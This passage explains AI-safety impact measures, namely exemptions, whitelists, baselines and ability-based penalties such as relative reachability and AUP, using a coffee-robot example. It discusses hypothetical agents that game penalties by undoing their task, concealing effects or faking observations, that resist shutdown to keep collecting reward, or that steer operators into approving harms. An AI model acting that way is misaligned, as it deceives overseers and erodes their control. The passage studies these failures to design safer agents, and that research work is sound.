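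They think the measure has to rate some effects as worse than others. When an agent changes the weather by moving around, the change usually doesn't matter, unless it causes a hurricane. If the measure gives a harmless change and a hurricane the same number, their penalties are equal for any weight $\beta$, so no choice of $\beta$ will make the agent accept the first and avoid the second.

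## The answer that the task's own effects should be exempt

Designers can exempt the task's intended effects, such as the coffee on the desk, from the penalty, so that the reward only has to outweigh the penalty on the remaining effects. This makes the robot much less prone to inaction. When the served coffee led to eight further changes, the robot stayed idle at any weight above 1. If the coffee and those eight changes are exempt, the penalty counts only the money. Buying then scores $10 - \beta$, and the robot fetches coffee at any weight below 10.

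It still prefers the café to the kitchen, though, and somebody has to say which effects are exempt, or find a rule that does.

### A loophole for one specified effect

Armstrong and Levinstein let the designer name the effect to exempt, and they keep the broad penalty on everything else. They reason that people often have a much clearer idea of the good they want from an AI than of the harm it might do.

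Write $X$ for the event that the AI comes on and $\neg X$ for the event that it stays off, which is their baseline. If the AI sends its makers a sensible message, that alone makes the worlds different, and the simplest loophole exempts the message. The designers install a second device that sends a random message when the AI is off, and they compare only worlds in which the same message $O$ went out:

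$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X, O) - P(V_w \mid \neg X, O) \right|$$

Here $V_w$ stands for the values, in world $w$, of the many quantities the penalty tracks, and $R$ is the largest gap between the two probabilities. The message has the same effects in both kinds of world, so those effects cancel out. If the AI also took over a power station by some other means, it would still lose points, because the random device would not have done that. But the penalty doesn't limit what the message contains, and Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that the message can still be very dangerous. For instance, the AI might use it to persuade a reader to take over the power station on its behalf.

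Their set-up for stock market advice ties the exemption to a result instead:

1. There are a thousand stocks. If the AI is on, it recommends one of them. If it is off, a machine picks one at random.
2. The owners buy that stock. If it has outperformed all the others after a year, they announce that the advice was good. Call this announcement $A$.
3. The penalty compares worlds with the AI in which $A$ happened with worlds without the AI in which $A$ happened.
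4. The owners' profit occurs on both sides of the comparison, so the AI loses nothing for it. Anything the AI did besides giving good advice occurs on one side only, and it counts.

The random machine succeeds one time in a thousand. If the AI succeeded half the time, for example, its owners' chances would be 500 times higher, and that increase would add nothing to the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein call the AI in this role a "probability pump" because it makes more likely something that could have happened anyway. If the AI made its stock win by ruining the other 999 companies, the result would look very different from a world in which somebody had picked a lucky stock, and the penalty would be large.

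They use the announcement because it is easier to define than getting rich. It would be dangerous as a goal for the AI, which could bring about the announcement without making any profit. It serves only as a sign of success in the world without the AI, where nobody is trying to fake it.

The set-up works best when success without the AI is not too unlikely. A lucky stock pick is fairly ordinary, but it would be very strange for a random device to print the formula for a cancer cure. The few worlds where that happened might be odd in other ways, which would make them a poor standard for the AI's behaviour.

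In the coffee case, the method looks only at mornings when coffee arrives and compares those with the robot to those without it. The owner drinks the coffee and finishes her letter in both cases, so neither effect is penalized. If she normally brews her own, the missing beans and the dirty pot mostly go unpenalized too. Making coffee then has a lower penalty than buying it, so this version could lead the robot to make it, which a plain exemption for the served coffee can't do. It does this by exempting whatever usually accompanies the result, including any usual harm.

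Armstrong and Levinstein also describe a way to get a large effect from two low-impact AIs. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser could deflect it. A single low-impact AI would refuse to aim the laser, because saving the Earth is an enormous impact. So one AI, Alice, calculates the x-coordinate and another, Bob, calculates the y-coordinate, and each considers only the worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses because the other coordinate is missing, so a correct answer changes almost nothing and gets almost no penalty. Both AIs are actually on, so the laser hits the asteroid.

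This trick fails if the AIs are robots that can move around and see each other. Each would have to act as though the other were off while watching it work, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect the robots' behaviour to become undefined. They considered having the AIs learn a general concept of low impact from the case in which the other is off. But "nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on" also fits that case, and they knew of no easy way to exclude such concepts. The trick also works only if each half of the task does nothing by itself, which isn't true of making coffee, because a robot that only grinds the beans has already used them up.

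### Lists of permitted changes

A loophole exempts one effect, whereas the whitelist Turner tried before he proposed attainable utility preservation permits many kinds of change and penalises all others. The agent assigns probabilities to what each object around it is, such as a vase or a heap of shards. If its actions shift those probabilities, it loses points in proportion to the shift, unless the change is on the list. Designers fill the list by showing the agent examples of acceptable changes. Each entry permits change in one direction only, so an agent allowed to mend a vase can still be penalised for breaking one.

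Turner tested this in 100 randomly generated gridworlds of up to five by five squares. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 objects. The agent with a whitelist broke none and completed every gridworld when sensor noise was reasonable. It failed a few when the noise was high.

A whitelist can also settle the choice between making and buying. Suppose the coffee robot's list permits coffee to appear on the desk, beans to become grounds, and filters and pots to get dirty. Making coffee then scores 10 at every penalty weight, while buying it scores $10 - \beta$ because spending money is still penalized. The robot makes the coffee, but only because the designer has written the recipe into the list. The entry for beans also lets the robot grind the whole bag without penalty, unless somebody adds a limit.

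Krakovna objected that a whitelist would make an agent much less useful on complex tasks. If designers don't know exactly what they want the agent to do, they can't list the changes it will need to make, and the agent can't come up with solutions they didn't foresee. She thought it would help if the agent could ask a person about changes that aren't on the list. Turner agreed, and thought the problem fairly benign if the agent could ask such questions. He worried more that an intelligent agent would do great damage entirely through permitted changes, or through quirks in how it recognised objects.

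Krakovna also gave an example of delayed effects, in which an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt. In a vase factory, the belt may carry the vase to the next stage of production, but elsewhere it may drop the vase on the floor. Whether the list should allow the change from "vase near belt" to "vase on belt" therefore depends on what the belt does next. Unless the penalty reliably accounts for such consequences, the list has to reflect accurate causal information about each task, which she thought was a lot to require.

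Some damage doesn't change what any object is. Turner's own example was passing a strong magnet over a hard drive, which damages the drive but leaves it a hard drive. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, he judged that an unconfigured whitelist would pass only the vase test among his seven gridworlds, and that a properly filled one would pass all but two. In one of those two, the agent has to avoid pushing a box into a corner from which it can't retrieve it, which would change the box's position but not what it is.

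The agent could also fill the list by asking for the entries it needs, as Zhang, Durfee and Singh proposed in papers from 2018 and 2020. According to Lindner and colleagues' summary of that work, the agent asks a human overseer which features of its surroundings it may change, and it picks the questions whose answers would be most informative.

The choice of question can matter a great deal. Suppose the coffee robot treats every feature except the coffee as off limits until its owner says otherwise, and she will answer only one question. The robot should ask whether it may spend her money, because a yes lets it buy coffee at the café. Permission to use the beans wouldn't be enough, because making coffee also changes the filter and the pot. The robot doesn't need to ask about the vase, because it can walk round it.

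This seems better than a fixed list, because the owner doesn't have to list everything in her house. But the robot can ask only about features that its model contains. If the model has no feature for the guests who are coming tonight, the robot can't find out that the owner is saving the beans for them. And if she permits the robot to change one feature, that doesn't specify what else may change with it.

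### Pink cars and replicating paint

Designers could avoid lists with a general rule that exempts whatever follows from completing the task. The *low impact* page tests this on an AI that has to paint all cars pink. People will notice the new colour, and some will ask what happened to their car. If those reactions count towards the penalty, the AI has a reason to stop people from seeing their cars, so the reactions have to be exempt.

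But suppose the AI uses paint made of tiny self-replicating machines. After the cars are pink, the machines keep copying themselves and eat some innocent bystanders. That also follows from painting the cars, so the same rule exempts it. People would accept the gasps but not the machines. A rule that relies on that difference is value-laden, meaning nobody can apply it without knowing what people care about, and the penalty was supposed to work without that knowledge.

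The page suggests that the penalty could exempt the consequences that most ways of doing the task share, and count only the unusual ones. For example, most ways of painting a car pink lead people to notice that it is pink, and only a few lead to replicating machines. This repair might not require value judgments.

A designer would then need a rule for counting the ways to do the task. If she lists spray paint, brushes, vinyl wrap and replicating machines, the machines are one method in four. If she counts every possible machine design separately, there may be millions of them against a few kinds of ordinary paint, and replication becomes the normal result. The page leaves open whether anyone can state such a rule rigorously, and whether it would have further problems.

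Its counterexample is an AI that has to shut down a nuclear plant. Suppose seven of the ten ways of doing this release some radioactivity. Because most of the ways cause a release, the release is exempt from the penalty, and the AI has no reason to choose one of the three clean methods. If the designers instead penalise any departure from the typical result, the AI loses points for releasing less than usual, although people would want it to err on the side of releasing nothing.

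A stricter rule would exempt only the consequences that *every* way of doing the task shares. This comes close to Krakovna's definition of a side effect as an unnecessary disruption, and it gives the right answer for the plant, since the clean methods show that the release is avoidable. But it gives the wrong answer for the cars, because the AI could paint a car at night and leave it under a tarpaulin without anybody noticing, so the gasps count against the AI again. The right threshold is therefore strict for the plant but lenient for the cars, and the number of methods that share a consequence does not show which threshold a new task needs.

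A rule based on causes does better in both cases. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to their effects, to find the effects that come from the goal state itself. They propose this to stop an agent from cancelling the benefits of its own task, but it could also determine which effects to exempt. The exemption would cover people's gasps, because they gasp at the car being pink. It would not cover the machines' replication, which results from what the paint is made of and would happen even if the machines were green. It would also not cover the escape of radioactivity, which results from how the AI shuts the plant down rather than from the plant being off.

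This rule still exempts harm that the result causes. If a hospital loses power because the plant is off, the blackout is an effect of the goal state, so it is exempt. The graph also has to treat the paint's colour and its composition as separate variables. If a designer draws a single variable for "covered in this paint", the gasps and the replication both follow from it, and both are exempt. Lindner and colleagues also note that many tasks have no distinct goal state, because the agent collects reward bit by bit. It is an open question how to extend the method to such tasks.

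### Asking people to approve the large effects

The *low impact* page has a fallback in case no such rule exists. The good further effects of a task may be few enough to write down. Once the operators have specified that a cancer cure is allowed to make people feel healthier and leave more of them alive and using resources, the AI can minimise all other effects. The operators could also use the measure to sort a plan's effects by size and review the large ones before the AI acts. If the measure is reliable, they would then know about every large effect.

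Lindner and colleagues make a similar suggestion for reinforcement learning. A high penalty would prompt the agent to ask its designer for feedback, rather than simply lowering the agent's score. They think this could help when the task reward and the penalty conflict, as in the case of the coffee on the desk.

Approval makes a crude measure less harmful. In the chemical plant, where the system released 2 kilograms of a toxic compound to avoid releasing 5 kilograms of oxygen, an operator who saw both figures would immediately choose to release the oxygen. The measure doesn't have to rank the toxic compound correctly, but it does have to bring it to her attention. If she reviews only releases above 3 kilograms, she sees the oxygen and misses the toxic compound.

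The AI can also influence its operators. According to the page, an AI that plans over several tasks may have a reason to get its programmers to approve more consequences, or to look for consequences they are likely to approve by mistake. This is a small worry for a household with one coffee robot, but it matters more for an AI whose plans are too complicated for its operators to check.

### What the agent intends and what its owner intends

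The exemption is for intended effects, so a formal definition of intention might determine which effects qualify. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition that applies to AI systems. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent, supposing that action also produced the outcome.

In their examples, Alice waters her plants, and they grow. She would not want to water them if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends the growth. Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He would not set the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. But he would still set the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

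Leaving out some detail, the formal condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[U_Y].$$

The left side is the expected utility of the policy $\pi$ that the agent follows. The right side is the expected utility of an alternative policy $\hat{\pi}$ in an altered world, where the outcomes in the set $Y$ turn out as they would have under $\pi$. The set must contain nothing superfluous, which keeps out effects that play no part in the agent's choice. (The full version also restricts the circumstances in which $Y$ stays fixed, so that lucky accidents don't qualify.)

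Under the task reward alone, fetching coffee is worth 10 to the coffee robot. Standing idle is also worth 10 if the coffee is certain to appear, so the condition holds and the robot intends the coffee. Standing idle is worth 0 if the pot is certain to get dirty, so the robot does not intend the dirty pot.

Ward and colleagues describe a coffee robot that acquires beans, operates an espresso machine and resists any attempt to switch it off before it has fetched the coffee. Under their definition, the robot intends each of these steps, because it would skip any step whose result was guaranteed anyway. They count this as a strength of the definition, which is meant to capture an agent's reasons for acting, including its instrumental goals. But exempting intended effects from a penalty would be alarming, because the robot would be penalized for the dirty pot but not for resisting the person trying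 to switch it off.

The agent's intentions can also differ from those of its designers. Ward and colleagues discuss agents that other researchers trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on that version, it ignored the coin and carried on to the end, so getting the coin was not, by itself, its reason for going there. Agents trained with coins in many places did go for the coin. An exemption for what the first agent intends would cover reaching the end of the level but not getting the coin, which was the designers' whole task.

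It can also be hard to tell what an agent intends. Ward and colleagues infer intent by guaranteeing an outcome and checking whether the agent then changes its behaviour. They asked the language model GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. A naive reading of the test is that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues think the extra sentence may instead have alerted it to what the text was about, or shifted its priorities from being helpful to being harmless.

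The definition could, in principle, apply to the owner. She asks for coffee to stay awake and finish her work, and she might not ask if she were certain to do both anyway. This identifies the benefits she set the task for, but it requires a model of what she wants, and it exempts too little. An exemption also has to cover effects that people don't intend but would accept. A doctor who sets an AI to cure cancer doesn't intend hospitals to lose income, and someone who orders pink cars need not intend the gasps, but neither of them minds these effects.

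Lawyers have a wider notion, indirect intent, which includes the almost certain side effects of what somebody directly intends. It would cover the lost hospital income and also the destruction of Alice's car, which Bob knew he would cause.

### Actions that serve only to lower the penalty

Later in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner uses "intent" in a narrower sense. People had pointed out tricks by which an agent could lower its penalty without having less effect. It might delay an effect until after the period the penalty covers, prepare in advance to soften people's reactions to its plan, or conceal what it had done. It might even build a device that falsified the agent's observations, so that its ability to pursue other goals seemed unchanged.

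His proposed check, *intent verification*, relies on the fact that none of this helps with the task. An agent working only towards its goal should take an action only if it expects the action to make the goal more attainable than doing nothing would. Turner therefore adds a penalty to every action that fails this test. The coffee robot passes when it walks to the kitchen or grinds the beans, but fails if it hides the cup behind a monitor so that nobody reacts to it, because hiding the cup does nothing to get coffee onto the desk.

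The check applies to single steps, and those steps must be small. An action as broad as "go to the shop and buy food" could include some concealment and still bring the goal closer overall. For such cases, Turner suggests that the agent follow the plan it would choose without the penalty and stop when the plan becomes too disruptive.

Harmful methods pass intent verification as long as they work. Walking through the vase gets the coffee there sooner, and releasing the replicating paint turns cars pink, so both pass. The ordinary penalty still has to deter them, and it still counts the coffee on the desk as an impact. Intent verification therefore removes the agent's reason to hide or obstruct the results of its task, but it doesn't exempt those results from the penalty.

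The test also discourages some ordinary good manners. If the robot spills coffee on its way back from the desk, mopping the floor doesn't help deliver the coffee, so the robot loses points for mopping. Turner conceded that the test might be too strict, but he preferred that to a test that was too lax. He said he expected it to work, but left open whether some bad behaviour could escape both the test and the ordinary penalty.

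## The answer that the agent should be compared with a different baseline

Designers can also change the baseline, the state of the world against which they measure the robot's effects. This answer addresses a fault that researchers call *offsetting*. The robot serves the coffee, collects its 10 points, and then pours the coffee away, because it still loses points while the served coffee differs from the baseline.

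As with the agent that deflected the asteroid, a larger reward doesn't help, because the robot keeps its reward whether or not it pours. If the penalty has any positive weight, the robot gains by pouring.

### The vase on the conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues designed a gridworld to isolate the fault. A conveyor belt carries a vase towards its end, where the vase will fall off and break. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt and should then leave the vase alone.

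Suppose the reward is 10 points and the episode lasts 20 steps. The agent loses 0.2 points at every step where the vase differs from how it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start.

1. At step 1, the agent lifts the vase off the belt and earns 10 points. In the inaction baseline the vase is still on the belt, so the agent loses 0.2.
2. If the agent leaves the vase alone, it loses another 0.2 at each of the other 19 steps. At first the vase is in a different place from the baseline vase, and later it is whole while the baseline vase is broken. The agent ends with 6 points.
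3. If the agent instead puts the vase back at step 2, and the vase falls when it would have fallen anyway, the agent loses nothing more. It ends with 9.8 points.

The agent therefore does best by rescuing the vase and then letting it break.

The *low impact* page describes a much worse case. An AI cures cancer, and the worldwide death rate is one of the quantities it tries to leave unchanged. Fewer people die after the cure, so the AI kills enough people to bring the rate back up. Unlike the agent with the vase, this AI doesn't undo its task, so a designer who checked only that the cure worked and the patients were well would find nothing wrong.

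### Three baselines for the same vase

The agent's behaviour after the rescue depends on the baseline. The table is based on the assumption that breaking the vase counts as a larger change than moving it.

| Baseline | The baseline vase, late in the episode | Cost of leaving the real vase off the belt | What the agent does after the rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Whole, on the belt | A little at every step, because it has moved | Keeps the vase from breaking |
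| Inaction | Broken | Points at every step | Puts the vase back on the belt |
| Stepwise inaction | Whole, off the belt | Nothing after the first step | Leaves the vase alone |

The starting-state baseline works here because the designers want the agent to prevent what is about to happen. With sushi on the belt, the same baseline gives the agent a reason to interfere. In the coffee robot's house, the robot would be penalized when the post arrived, even though it didn't cause that.

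The inaction baseline solves that problem, since the post would have arrived anyway. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that nobody turned on. Later work mostly uses a slightly different baseline, in which the agent is present but idle. Lindner and colleagues point out that even an idle agent can influence its surroundings by being there. For example, the owner might wait for an idle robot to bring her coffee when she would otherwise have made her own.

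### Charging each change once

Let $s_t^{(k)}$ be the state the world would be in at time $t$ if the agent acted normally for the first $k$ steps and did nothing after that. The inaction baseline is $s_t^{(0)}$, and the stepwise inaction baseline is $s_t^{(t-1)}$, which leaves out only the agent's last action.

With the same numbers as before, the agent earns 10 points and loses 0.2 when it lifts the vase off the belt. At step 2, the vase is already off the belt in the baseline. If the agent does nothing, the actual state matches the baseline, so the agent loses no more points and ends with 9.8. If it puts the vase back, the actual state differs from the baseline, and the agent loses another 0.2.

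The agent receives a penalty for each change only once, when it earns any reward for that change. Undoing the change is a new change with its own penalty, so the agent no longer has a reason to offset it. Likewise, once the cancer cure is in use, the lower death rate is part of the baseline, so killing people to raise the rate would add to the penalty.

### Effects that come later

This simple comparison misses delayed damage. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. One step later, the vase is in the air and still whole. By the time it hits the ground, doing nothing at the last step could not have saved it, so the baseline contains a broken vase too and the agent receives no penalty for the breakage.

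The usual fix is to compare *inaction rollouts*, which are simulated futures in which the agent does nothing more. Suppose an agent puts a vase on the belt, two steps from the end. The vase breaks two steps later in the rollout from the actual state, but stays whole on the floor in the rollout from the stepwise baseline. The penalty for putting the vase on the belt then includes this difference.

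According to Krakovna and colleagues, Turner's method compares the two futures at a single later step, which is easy to compute but misses any damage after that step. They compare the futures at every step instead. For the simplest measure they consider, the penalty is

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, d\!\left(s_{t+k}^{(t)};\, s_{t+k}^{\prime\,(t)}\right),$$

where the two states are those reached $k$ steps into each simulation, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later differences less weight. A lasting difference that begins $n$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^n$ of what it would count for now. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a vase that breaks in two steps counts for 98% of the full amount, while one that breaks in 500 steps counts for less than 1%. Very slow damage can therefore still escape.

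Doing nothing can also be harmful. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a highway, which would probably crash if it did nothing. The inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent took over from a human driver while the car was moving. They say the baseline should represent a safe policy, but experts need time to design one and can't always do it.

Krakovna and colleagues give the baseline a different purpose. It represents what happens by default, whether good or bad, so that the agent isn't blamed for events it didn't cause. This is convincing when somebody else put the vase on the belt, but less so when the agent is already driving a car, because the agent helped create the situation in which doing nothing is dangerous.

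### The front door

The stepwise baseline also removes the agent's motive for undoing things that people would want undone. In another example from the 2020 paper, an agent has to go to a shop and opens the front door to leave. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside the house.

Suppose the agent earns 10 points for reaching the shop, the measure counts only the vase, and the agent loses 1 point for each difference from the baseline. With the stepwise baseline and simulated futures, the agent loses a point when it opens the door, because the vase would break if it then did nothing. It loses this point even if it closes the door a moment later. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default, so the agent can walk away and finish with 9 points. Closing the door would save the vase, but the agent would lose another point for departing from the default if the measure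 penalizes improvements as well as damage. If the measure ignores improvements, the agent avoids that second penalty but still gains nothing by closing the door.

The inaction baseline does better here. The vase would have stayed whole if the agent had never left the house, so if the penalty is applied once, at the end, the agent scores 10 if it closes the door and 9 if it doesn't.

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, a post by Victoria Krakovna (as Vika, 2020), gives an example with higher stakes. An agent has to drive along a straight road, and further on a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. Once the agent accelerates, the car keeps moving by default. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default, so the agent would probably be penalized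 for stopping.

Stuart Armstrong commented that this shows that the stepwise penalty is time-inconsistent. Before accelerating, the agent counts the collision as damage, but a moment later it counts it as the normal course of events. Another commenter suggested comparing both options with the present state, since killing someone is presumably a bigger change than braking. Turner liked this baseline but thought it would give the agent strong reasons to avoid shutdown. An agent that is switched on and could stay on would count letting somebody switch it off as a very large change.

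### Undoing the means and keeping the result

Lindner and colleagues use much the same distinction that Filan raised with Turner to decide when offsetting is desirable. An agent should undo instrumental effects, such as the open door, but keep the task's consequences, such as the rescued vase. None of the three baselines implements this rule.

The coffee robot shows how both baselines can fail. Suppose it makes coffee with $\beta = 1$, changing four features and scoring 6. With the inaction baseline and a single penalty at the end of the morning, it can raise its score to 7 by washing the pot, and to 8 by also pouring the coffee away, so the owner gets a clean pot and no coffee. With the stepwise baseline, it has already been penalized for dirtying the pot, and washing it is a further change that lowers the score to 5, so the owner gets coffee and a dirty pot.

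In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues suggest keeping the inaction baseline, which allows all offsetting, and using the task reward to protect the result. The agent would earn reward in every state where the task is complete, rather than once on completing it. In the vase example, it would earn 1 point at each step while the vase is intact and nothing once it breaks. With a penalty of 0.2 per step, putting the vase back would lose the agent more reward than it saves in penalties. They argue that although designers can't be expected to list everything an agent should not do, specifying what it should do includes saying which effects belong to the task.

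This is reasonable for the vase but harder to apply to the coffee. If the robot earns points for every minute that coffee is on the desk, it has a reason to stop the owner from drinking it. The designer would have to reward a state such as "she has coffee or has drunk it". The cancer cure is harder still. An AI that earns reward while cancer is curable can keep earning it while killing other people, so the reward would also have to cover the lower death rate.

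Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to the proposal:

- The finished state can have harmful side effects of its own. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing the task may also be large enough to make it seek that state in spite of the harm.
- Many tasks have no distinct finished state to reward.
- An agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a new reason to prevent people from switching it off.

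The last objection is a problem for the coffee robot. If the robot gets a single reward on delivery, that reward gives it no reason to stay switched on once the coffee is on the desk. With continuing rewards, it would have a reason to resist shutdown even after delivery if being switched off ended them.

Vika offers a fallback for tasks where designers can't write such a reward. Whenever the agent earns a task reward, the inaction baseline restarts from the current state. In the vase example, the baseline restarts with the vase off the belt, so the agent has no reason to put it back. On the way to the shop, the agent earns nothing until it arrives, so the baseline still includes the undamaged house and the agent has a reason to close the door. The fallback works only if rewards are sparse, with no small ones for partial progress. It also needs simulated futures at each restart and at the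 end to catch delayed damage.

This gets the order of events slightly wrong for the coffee robot. The baseline restarts when the robot delivers the coffee, and the new baseline already includes the dirty pot, so the robot has a reason to wash up before delivery but not afterwards. The coffee might be lukewarm by the time the owner gets it.

The inaction baseline is also less practical. An agent can compute the stepwise baseline from the previous state alone, whereas the inaction baseline also depends on how much time has passed since the start. Vika suggests either picking one state at random from the simulated idle future or applying a single penalty at the start for the agent's whole plan. The second option requires a complete model of the environment, while the first only requires the agent to predict what happens when it does nothing.

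### Whether a low-impact agent should clean up

In online discussions of Turner's proposals, Turner and Filan disagreed about whether a low-impact agent should ever offset its effects. Turner wanted a measure that gives an agent no incentive to lower its penalty by making the world more like it was, or would have been. Filan thought that an agent that has radically changed the world should try to put it back.

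One of Filan's examples is an agent that turns the world into diamond mines, notices that no humans are left, and restores them. Turner replied that the agent shouldn't have turned the world into mines in the first place. He wanted to measure impact throughout the agent's actions, because comparing only the beginning and the end would allow almost anything as long as the agent cleaned up afterwards. A low-impact agent would dig a few diamond mines with little disruption, leaving nothing to clean up.

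Filan agreed that the plan was unacceptable, but argued that once an agent has carried it out, it should restore the humans, so a measure that discourages this is flawed. He also described a less extreme case, in which the cheapest way to cool a data centre would double the nitrogen in the atmosphere, but the agent could cheaply build machines to bring the level back to normal. Turner found this more reasonable, provided that nothing went wrong with the machines.

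Turner and Filan were partly answering different questions. Turner's objection is strong against an agent that *plans* to make a mess and clean it up, since somebody might switch it off halfway through or the clean-up might fail. Filan's is strong once damage has happened, especially by accident. If the coffee robot knocks a cup off the table, it should sweep up the pieces, and penalizing it for sweeping protects nobody. But an agent that is allowed to clean up still needs a way to tell which changes to reverse, or it will pour away the coffee it fetched as well as sweeping up the broken cup.

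### The charge that remains

The stepwise baseline stops the robot from pouring the coffee away after delivery, but it doesn't change the original calculation. Making coffee still changes four features and buying it changes two, so the robot still goes to the café, or does nothing if the penalty weight is too high.

Comparing simulated futures can increase the first penalty, because the finished letter and other later changes appear only in the future with coffee. A simulation that counts a vase's fall from a high-rise also counts the work the owner does once she is awake.

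The robot can lower this penalty before it delivers anything. If its reward doesn't distinguish between kinds of coffee, it might serve decaf so that the owner dozes off and never finishes the letter. The *low impact* page describes a larger-scale version, in which an AI carries out an important task in the way least likely to achieve the task's purpose. Turner calls this *ex ante* offsetting when the agent builds the undoing into its plan from the start, for instance with a device that rescues the vase and then puts it back, all at the press of a single button. He wasn't sure whether to include a cancer cure that kills each patient on the day the cancer would have. He also worried that a strict ban would be too broad, because an agent could hardly build a self-driving car to take somebody to work if every movement of the car incurred its own penalty.

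## The answer that the penalty should fall on lost or gained abilities

The robot goes to the café because its penalty depends on the count of changed features, and a new baseline doesn't alter that count. Designers can instead replace the deviation measure, so that the robot loses points for changes in what it *could* do next. It then loses few points for dirtying a pot, which it can wash, and more for using the last of the beans, because it can't make coffee tomorrow.

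### Why abilities might be a better measure than changes

A measure of physical change can rank effects absurdly. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) discusses an AI whose actions leave the Earth very slightly unbalanced, so that the planets' orbits shift noticeably within a billion years. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial by comparison.

Turner's examples in *Towards a New Impact Measure* suggest that abilities give a more sensible ranking of impacts. An agent that has made one paperclip can still do almost everything it could do before, but an agent that has turned the planet into paperclips can't, because it will never get the energy back.

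In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues start from the premise that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else later in the same place. If the agent breaks a vase, it can't do any later task that needs the vase, such as putting flowers in it. Designers then have to describe possible future tasks instead of possible side effects, which Krakovna and colleagues consider simpler.

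### Relative reachability

The *reachability* of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right].$$

Here $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount that makes distant states count for less. At $\gamma_r = 0.9$, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. At $\gamma_r = 1$, reachability is the agent's best chance of ever reaching the state.

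Krakovna and colleagues define relative reachability as the average loss of reachability over all states:

$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{z} \max\big\{0,\; R(s'; z) - R(s; z)\big\}.$$

Here $s$ is the actual state, $s'$ is the baseline state, and the sum runs over all $K$ possible states $z$. A state $z$ that is easier to reach from $s$ than from $s'$ adds nothing to the sum.

Suppose a kitchen contains three eggs and a vase, each whole or broken, which makes 16 states. We ignore the robot's position and set $\gamma_r = 1$. The robot can reach all 16 states at the start. If it makes an omelette with the three eggs, it can reach only two, one with the vase whole and one with the vase broken, so the penalty is 14/16. If it also breaks the vase, it can reach only one, and the penalty is 15/16.

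Breaking the vase therefore adds to the penalty even though the omelette was already irreversible. A penalty that measures only whether the robot can return to the baseline would be 1 whether or not the vase is broken. But breaking the vase adds only 1/16 after the omelette, compared with 8/16 if the robot hasn't cooked, because each broken egg has already halved the number of states the robot can reach. A penalty weight high enough to stop the robot from breaking the vase while crossing the room may therefore be too low to stop it from doing so while making breakfast.

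The formula also doesn't reflect scarcity in some cases. Suppose the tin holds up to 20 scoops of beans, which gives 21 possible levels, and the robot can't restock it. Every scoop the robot uses puts one more level out of reach and adds 1/21 to the penalty, whether it is the first scoop or the last. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people care more about being able to reach, and learning those weights from human feedback.

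### The future-task reward

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues turns the penalty into a reward for what the agent could still do. At each step the agent receives, on top of its task reward,

$$\beta D \sum_i F(i)\, v_i, \qquad \text{where } v_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{n_i}\big].$$

- $i$ is a possible future task, which consists of reaching one particular state.
- $F(i)$ is the probability that task $i$ comes next. Krakovna and colleagues make every state equally likely.
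- $n_i$ is the number of steps the agent would need for task $i$ if it started from the current state, so the value $v_i$ is higher for tasks that it could finish sooner.
- $D$ is 1 if the current task has ended and $1-\gamma$ otherwise, where $\gamma$ is the discount per step.
- $\beta$ sets how much future tasks matter compared with the current one. They choose the highest value at which the agent still completes its current task.

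This reward alone would bring back the motive to push the sushi off the belt, since some future tasks involve it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add an imaginary second agent, which starts each future task from the inaction baseline. The real agent earns the reward for a task only when both have finished it. If the second agent needs $m_i$ steps, the value becomes

$$v_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\max(n_i,\, m_i)}\big].$$

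Suppose the second agent needs three steps to complete a task and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the real agent has caused damage and now needs five steps, the value falls from 0.73 to 0.59. If it has made the task easier and needs only one step, it still has to wait for the second agent, so the value stays at 0.73. Once the human has eaten the sushi in the baseline, the second agent can't complete any task that involves it, so the real agent gains nothing by saving it. When each action has only one possible outcome, this reward produces the same incentives as relative reachability.

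### Making or buying, with three other goals

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) uses goals in place of states. In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues, its deviation measure is

$$d_{AU}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \left| V_r(s'_t) - V_r(s_t) \right|.$$

Again, $s_t$ is the actual state and $s'_t$ the baseline state at time $t$. $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of other goals, each written as a reward function $r$. $V_r(s)$ is the most reward the agent could expect for goal $r$ if it started in state $s$ and pursued only that goal. The agent doesn't have to pursue any of these goals. Turner compares attainable utility to how many more dollars someone could earn within a year by acting optimally, rather than how many she has now.

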